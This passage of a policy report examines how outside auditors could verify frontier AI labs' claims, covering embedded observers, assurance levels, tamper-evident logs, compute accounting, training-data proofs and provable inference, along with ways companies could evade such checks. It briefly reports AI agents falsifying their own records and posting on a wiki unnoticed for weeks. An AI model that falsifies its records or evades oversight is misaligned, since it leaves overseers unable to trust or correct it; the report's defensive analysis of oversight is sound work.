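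Like the NTSB, this investigator would start work only after someone knew about an incident. It could have found out what OpenAI did about the German wiki, but probably not before the Nightingale researchers published the posts. It would work best with a duty to report incidents and protection for employees who speak up.

### Permanent staff inside labs

The policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that people from outside organisations work in AI labs permanently. They would read the company's internal messages and logs, eat in the cafeteria and ask to speak to executives. They would also investigate incidents when the government asked. Leicht wants them to watch the company as a whole because it can make dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test.

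Having an observer there every day could overcome the main weakness of an announced visit, which is that a company can behave better until the visitors leave. The observer would also learn what is normal. METR's team mistook an agent's name for a project title until its third visit to OpenAI. Someone who had worked there for months might have known whom to ask on the first day.

Leicht prefers independent evaluators to civil servants because the evaluators have the expertise and already know the labs' staff. They could also serve whichever part of the government ends up responsible for AI. He thinks having officials in company offices would be too intrusive, and compares it with the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms.

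Observers risk coming to see things as their hosts do, as American bank supervisors did. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stationed examiners inside large banks, and found the examiners too deferential. One supervisor told him that the capture was visible within three weeks. Leicht accepts this risk and suggests rotating evaluators and supporting more organisations. He also argues that evaluators could be tougher if the government required their presence, because they would no longer need the company's goodwill.

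Leicht would prefer a law but doubts Congress would pass one in time. As a fallback, he proposes that the White House tell companies it wants evaluators inside, and call a chief executive when something looks wrong. Companies might well agree, since they want to stay on good terms with the administration. But an arrangement that depends on a phone call would give observers little protection if they found something the White House wanted to keep quiet.

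| Arrangement | Who chooses the observer | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | None beyond the contract | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| EU code of practice | The company | Tests before release, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Access to the model, backed by fines | In force |
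| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed firms | Continuous assessment | Introduced; not passed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Can keep a model off the market | Introduced; not passed |
| NTSB-style board | The government | Subpoenas | Proposal |
| Staff inside labs | The government and evaluators | Daily access | Proposal |

### Four levels of assurance

Most of these arrangements do not specify how much an auditor must see before giving an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief check from a deep one.

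| Level | What auditors have to work with | What they can vouch for | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period and mostly information from the company | Mainly claims about one AI system, if the company has told the truth | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More internal information and less reliance on the company's word | Claims about risks across the company as well as its systems | A near-term goal for leading developers |
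| AAL-3 | The relevant systems and internal processes, with few assumptions | Company-wide claims, but without excluding serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that still work if the company tries to deceive | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

At the higher levels, auditors would need access to the model's internals and training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including access to internal data and about 15 interviews, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

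A required level would make it harder to present a quick check as a thorough one. The accord doesn't require one, so a company could meet its commitment with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. Judging by the scale, the auditors hired this month may catch a careless false claim, but they can't rule out that a company determined to deceive them has succeeded.

Several of the scale's designers work for organisations that audit AI companies or want to, so they would benefit if governments adopted the scale. This conflict of interest is a reason for regulators to set the levels themselves, although the paper states plainly how little current audits can guarantee.

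### Objections to stronger access

Companies worry that observers will leak their secrets. An auditor who works for several rivals could unintentionally carry ideas between them, and a stolen copy of a model could do far more harm than a stolen set of accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and potential buyers already see valuable secrets on similar terms. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, so auditors should have access to model weights only when they need it to answer a question.

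There may also be too few people to do the work. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took nearly 140 working days. Repeating it four times a year at all six companies in the accord would take about 3,400 days, or roughly 15 people working full time. The study covered only one subject, and an audit of ten subjects at the same depth would take about 150 people, all with skills that the labs pay very well for. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, but that relying on it alone would be unwise. If a law required audits before enough good auditors existed, companies would have to hire bad ones.

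A government that can send observers into a company can misuse what they find. Officials could favour a friendly company, punish a critic or pressure a lab to change what its models tell people. The US government already has considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government also reviews new models under a voluntary framework that it has not published. A coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), but The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing.

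This kind of secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a duty to report to Congress as well as the White House would help. Leicht's use of outside evaluators gives officials less direct access to company records, but the officials would still decide what to do with the results.

Finally, audits can turn into checklists. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, Khan (2026) objects that the proposal relies on audit methods that don't yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology also says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a law requires certificates anyway, auditors will probably check what is easy to check, such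 as whether a policy exists and somebody has signed it.

The Gujarat remedy applies only partly to AI audits. Engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and show that an auditor's reading was false. A second auditor at an AI lab could rerun a test and expose an invented score, but if both auditors used the same poor test, they would agree and both be wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. This gives auditors more discretion, so it matters even more that the company doesn't choose the auditors.

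## Which records of training and evaluation would expose misconduct?

Even an auditor the company didn't choose will miss misconduct if they ask for the wrong records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of information an auditor might want, ranging from policies and organisation charts, to internal reports, to incident records and staff interviews, to logs and code. Policies are the easiest to share, but a company that breaks its rules can show an auditor the same rulebook as one that follows them. Incident records, test outputs and logs would probably look different at the two companies. They would also do the most damage if they leaked, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a "clean room" for the most sensitive material and time limits on auditors' access.

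### A record for each kind of misconduct

| Misconduct | Records most likely to expose it | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting test results | Complete list of test runs, raw outputs | Does the published score count every run? |
| Testing weakly on purpose | Evaluation code and settings, staff messages | Did the model get the tools and attempts it normally gets? |
| Breaking the safety framework | Minutes of release decisions, dated test results, logs of internal use | Did required tests come first, and who approved exceptions? |
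| Hiding incidents | Security alerts, incident tickets | Did staff follow up each serious alert and report it where required? |
| Training on test material | Training data, list of training runs | Do the test questions appear in the data? |

A company could test a model's hacking ability ten times, get success rates between 8% and 31%, and publish only the 8%. An auditor with the complete list of runs would see the other nine. The auditor would also need the raw outputs, because a faulty scoring program can mark a successful attack as a failure.

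Evaluation code can expose a weak test. If a company gives its model twenty attempts at each task when advertising the model's coding skill but only one in the safety test, the settings files will contain both numbers. The files won't show the reason for the difference, which may have been budget, so the auditor would also want the messages in which staff planned the test.

Records of dates can often expose breaches of a safety framework. Anthropic's admission that it finished some evaluations three days late, for example, relied on comparing a deadline with a completion date. Gomez and colleagues would also have auditors review "release gates", the points at which someone must approve a model before it goes further, and the controls on overriding them. A list of overrides would quickly show an auditor where somebody decided that a rule didn't apply.

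An auditor can look for hidden incidents by comparing records produced in different ways. Software raises security alerts automatically, while staff open incident tickets by hand, so a serious alert with no ticket is worth asking about. This comparison would make it fairly easy to check Representative Casar's claim that OpenAI's systems raised two alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

### Who draws the sample

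Nobody can read everything, so auditors have to sample. Suppose a company made 10,000 test runs in a year and misreported 20 of them. If an auditor checks 100 runs at random, the chance of catching at least one misreported run is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check about 1,500 runs, or closer to 1,400 if no run is drawn twice. If the auditor recognises only half of the misreported runs they read, they would need about 3,000.

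None of this holds if the company picks the runs. A dishonest company would choose 100 clean ones, and the auditor would have no chance of detecting misconduct, however carefully they read them. A bigger sample wouldn't help much, since the company could hand over 9,980 runs without including a bad one.

Auditors can do better than sampling at random from all runs if they have good reason to suspect where the misreporting is. If all 20 misreported runs are among 500 tests of biological knowledge, about 75 random draws from those 500 give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the suspicion is wrong, they will find nothing there, so it makes sense to draw some of the sample from the other runs.

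The company has to hand over the full list before anyone draws the sample, as election officials do in a risk-limiting audit. It also mustn't control the random numbers. If a program picked the runs using a number calculated from the list, the company could change a spelling in the list, see which runs came up, and try again until the sample missed all 20. With a sample of 100, each attempt would have an 82% chance of success. Auditors can prevent this by rolling dice after they receive the list.

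### Making records hard to change

A company could still alter its records between the test and the audit. To make this detectable, it can publish a hash of each file, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash reveals almost nothing about a long file, so the company can publish it without giving away secrets.

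A log of test runs could work as follows:

1. At the end of each day, the company's system adds the day's runs to the log, together with the previous day's hash.
2. It calculates a hash of the new entry and sends it to an outside body.
3. Months later, an auditor gets the log, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the outside body's copies.

If someone changes a result recorded in March, every hash from that result onwards stops matching. The company could also commit to a test plan before testing, including how many runs it will make and how it will score them. If it planned ten runs and gave the auditor only nine, the auditor would know to ask about the tenth.

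A hash can't bring back a deleted file. Election officials in Russia and India destroyed camera footage that critics wanted to examine, and a company could similarly say it had lost the logs. An outside body should therefore hold an encrypted copy of the records as well as the hashes. The company could keep the key but be required to give it to an auditor or a court.

A hash also does not prevent someone from entering a false result. *Inference Receipts* (2026), by the company Invariant Systems, proposes a chain of commitments recording which model produced which output, but it assumes that whoever writes the record is honest. The independent researcher Liang Song objects in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that anyone who relies on a signed receipt is taking the word of the company under suspicion. Song is right, but early commitment would still stop a company from changing its records once it knew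 which results were embarrassing. Commitment would be most useful if software wrote the log automatically and neither staff nor the AI agents under test could edit it, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July.

### Finding runs that aren't on the list

An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the company's list of runs with the computing power it used. Suppose the company has 10,000 AI chips, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The listed runs account for 6 million and idle time for another 0.5 million. The remaining 0.7 million chip-hours equal nearly 1,000 chips working all month, and the company should be able to explain how it used them.

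Purchase records would show how many chips the company owns. Electricity records could show whether chips the company reported as idle were in use, because busy chips draw much more power. A company that wanted to hide a large training run would then have to falsify figures that its suppliers and power company also hold. However, an auditor couldn't tell from power records whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and these records would miss work done on rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

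This method also can't find small runs, so it could reveal a secret training run but not a deleted safety test. A test that uses eight chips for ten hours takes 80 chip-hours, about 0.001% of the month's total.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a stronger check for training. An inspector would obtain a snapshot of part of the model's weights from every large training run. The developer would then have to supply a training transcript, which records the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to the snapshot. A developer that had hidden the run couldn't explain the snapshot. But developers won't want to reveal their data and weights, and repeating a whole run to check the transcript would take as much computation as the original.

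### Proving what went into training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check a training transcript with less computation. The company hands over the transcript, which consists of its data, code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The auditor can repeat a few randomly chosen segments of training and see whether they lead to roughly the same weights. The company also has to fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to construct a false history that ends in the right model.

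The most original check relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on the text in question

where loss is how badly the model predicts a text. The measure should jump just after the model trains on a text. To use it, the auditor finds the jump that the lowest tenth of unused texts fall below. If the model never saw the texts in the company's transcript, about 10% of them should fall below that line too. If only 2% do, the company skipped at most about a fifth of the data it claims to have used (2 divided by 10).

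These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training. They require an auditor who can see the data and weights and will keep them secret. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved the checks secure, and they say a check that uses little computing will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. That is a serious weakness for catching a company that trained on test questions, since a few hundred questions are a tiny part of the training data.

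*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the memorisation method also can't reliably detect undeclared extra data. The paper's own system makes a signed record of every training update, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It then replays a random 1% of updates to check that the data produced the recorded change. Replay alone would have a 1% chance of catching a single false update and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. In tests, the system caught nearly all data substitutions large enough to poison a model. An auditor could also search the record for a particular test question.

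Recording and replaying slowed training by up to 19% for a model with two billion parameters, the largest tested. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the slowdown would stay this small for them. The fast version also depends on the company being unable to tamper with the disguised program that signs the records, which is a strong assumption for a lab with excellent engineers and full control of its machines. A search for a test question's fingerprint would probably miss a reworded copy.

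### Audits inside secure hardware

An auditor may want to keep test questions secret from the company, while the company wants to keep its model's weights secret from the auditor. Some chips have a protected area that could run an agreed program on the questions and weights and release only the score. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, so the auditor can check that the company ran the right one. This is attractive for tests of dangerous abilities because a company can't train on questions it has never seen.

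Song objects that secure hardware moves trust to the chipmaker, whose keys and software have to be sound. The check also works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the declared protection for Nvidia's H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because a lab often has the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to attack them.

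Even perfect hardware could show only that an agreed test ran on a particular set of weights. The company might give customers a different model.

### Proving which model answered

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for checking which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights. When the model answers, the provider attaches a cryptographic proof that those weights produced the output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

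Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve took 39 minutes to make the commitment for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model, and that the commitment covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. As recently as February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, called this kind of proof infeasible for large models.

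Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, which is far too much for every reply. But if an auditor demanded proofs for one reply in 10,000, GPU time would rise by less than 1%. The auditor would have to choose the replies after the company had sent them. Otherwise, the company could use the right model only for the replies it knew would be checked.

FlashProve also checks less than the news reports suggest. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, that by default a proof covers only the single token the model rates most likely to follow a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. The proof doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and a reply that someone cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and its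 running code all match.

Another difficulty is that FlashProve proves the output of a simplified, whole-number version of the model. This version's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest company that serves the 16-bit model might therefore be unable to prove some of its replies.

Other systems make different compromises:

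| System | What it can check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One token by default, with secret weights | Simplified model, short passages |
| Sable | A whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | Closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs |
| FlashProve-Next | Random parts of the normal computation | By default, tolerates errors in just under half of it |

Song chose FlashProve-Next's default tolerance because common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect much more than half of the computation. But a company that carefully mixed two models could stay within that tolerance. Lowering it to a tenth of the computation would require 6.6 times as many samples. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also check random parts of a recorded computation,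 and they tested this on a model with seven billion parameters.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could use a method that takes much less computation. *DiFR* (2025) proposes rerunning a prompt with the same random choices and comparing the output. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, but 300 tokens are enough to tell almost perfectly whether the provider has compressed the model to four-bit numbers to save money. Some other replay methods compare the model's internal calculations, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a match in those calculations shows only that the text is consistent with the model. The provider could have produced the text some other way and calculated matching values afterwards.

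These methods could expose one important deception, which is giving testers a better-behaved model than the public gets. If Meta had committed to one set of weights for Llama 4, a proof could have revealed that the leaderboard entry used another. The proofs would also have to cover any separate safety filters, because a company could switch those off without changing the model's weights. But no proof about a model's output can reveal that the company deleted a bad result or hid a break-in.

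### Watching researchers at work

A simpler idea is to film the researchers and let the public watch. Cameras would record the work as it happened, and staff might be less willing to falsify a result while being filmed. Viewers could also learn who attended a meeting that the minutes describe in one line.

The election cameras are a discouraging precedent. They worked best on simple physical acts, such as putting a ballot in a box, while AI research mostly looks like people typing. If a lab with 3,000 employees filmed each of them for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, it would produce about 630 years of video annually, more than Russia's webcams recorded in the 2012 election. The video would also miss much of the work, because AI agents now write most of the leading labs' code.

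A public video stream sharp enough to make text readable would give secrets to rivals and perhaps dangerous biological information to everyone else. It would also expose staff to threats like those that followed the Atlanta video. People planning misconduct could talk off camera. Text logs are easier to search than video and harder to misread, so cameras would add most in the few places where logs are poor. For example, a company could record its release meetings and give the recordings to an outside body that would open them only for an investigation.

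### Total research transparency

The AI 2040 plan, by the AI Futures Project, goes much further. It describes an agreement between the United States and China under which the public could see nearly all frontier AI research immediately, including code, experiments and training runs. Model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information would stay inside the data centres. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run their own experiments on partly trained models.

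The best argument for this plan is that outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask for. METR's investigators had to work within agreed questions, and a company can easily answer a narrow question truthfully without mentioning something worse. Under the plan, thousands of people could follow up on anything odd, including researchers at rival labs, who have the expertise and a reason to look. A company that wanted to hide a training run would have to guess everything they might check.

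But secret projects could copy the published methods. The planners very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under their plan. They put the figure at 47% if auditors worked inside a secure boundary and released redacted reports, and at 14% if researchers and auditors couldn't leave or communicate with the outside. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone more worried about secret projects could accept these estimates and still reject the plan.

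To prevent theft of the weights, the planners would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, someone could still steal a one-terabyte model in under twelve days unless the theft was noticed in the outgoing data. The limit would also keep the public from receiving more than about 86 gigabytes of records a day. People would need AI systems to search the records that stay inside, and METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that such systems still read records unreliably.

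The planners also concede that labs might avoid research that could make them look bad, because they couldn't keep the results private. That would reduce the evidence of danger without anyone breaking a rule.

Auditors with full access to the records could probably catch most of the misconduct that the public could, provided the company didn't choose them and couldn't block their findings. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests a compromise in which the company publishes its redaction policy, and outsiders without a conflict of interest read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions removed important evidence. This would protect many more secrets than the AI 2040 plan, but the public would have to trust a small group of readers.

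### What no record can settle

Records rarely prove intent. Settings files might show that the company gave its model one attempt instead of twenty, and a message might show that a manager asked for this, but the manager may have wanted to save money. Interviews can help, although people who have done something wrong may lie. An auditor doesn't always have to establish intent, though. If a published score left out nine of ten runs, readers should know that whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

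Some runs will never be logged. For example, a researcher can try a few dangerous prompts on a model, dislike the answers and write nothing down. Comparing computing records wouldn't reveal such a small test, so the public would probably learn of it only if the researcher or a colleague spoke up.

Auditors also can't find the results of a test that nobody thought to run. OpenAI's agents posted on the German wiki for four weeks before the company's staff apparently noticed, although a log of the agents' web requests should have contained every post. Companies can exploit this by not looking for bad news, a risk that *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* raises. An honest company that never thought of a test and a dishonest one that avoided it would have the same gap in their files. One partial remedy is to record the tests that staff proposed and managers turned down, with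 the reasons. An auditor could then start with, for example, a test that a lab's safety team had requested three times and never got permission to run.
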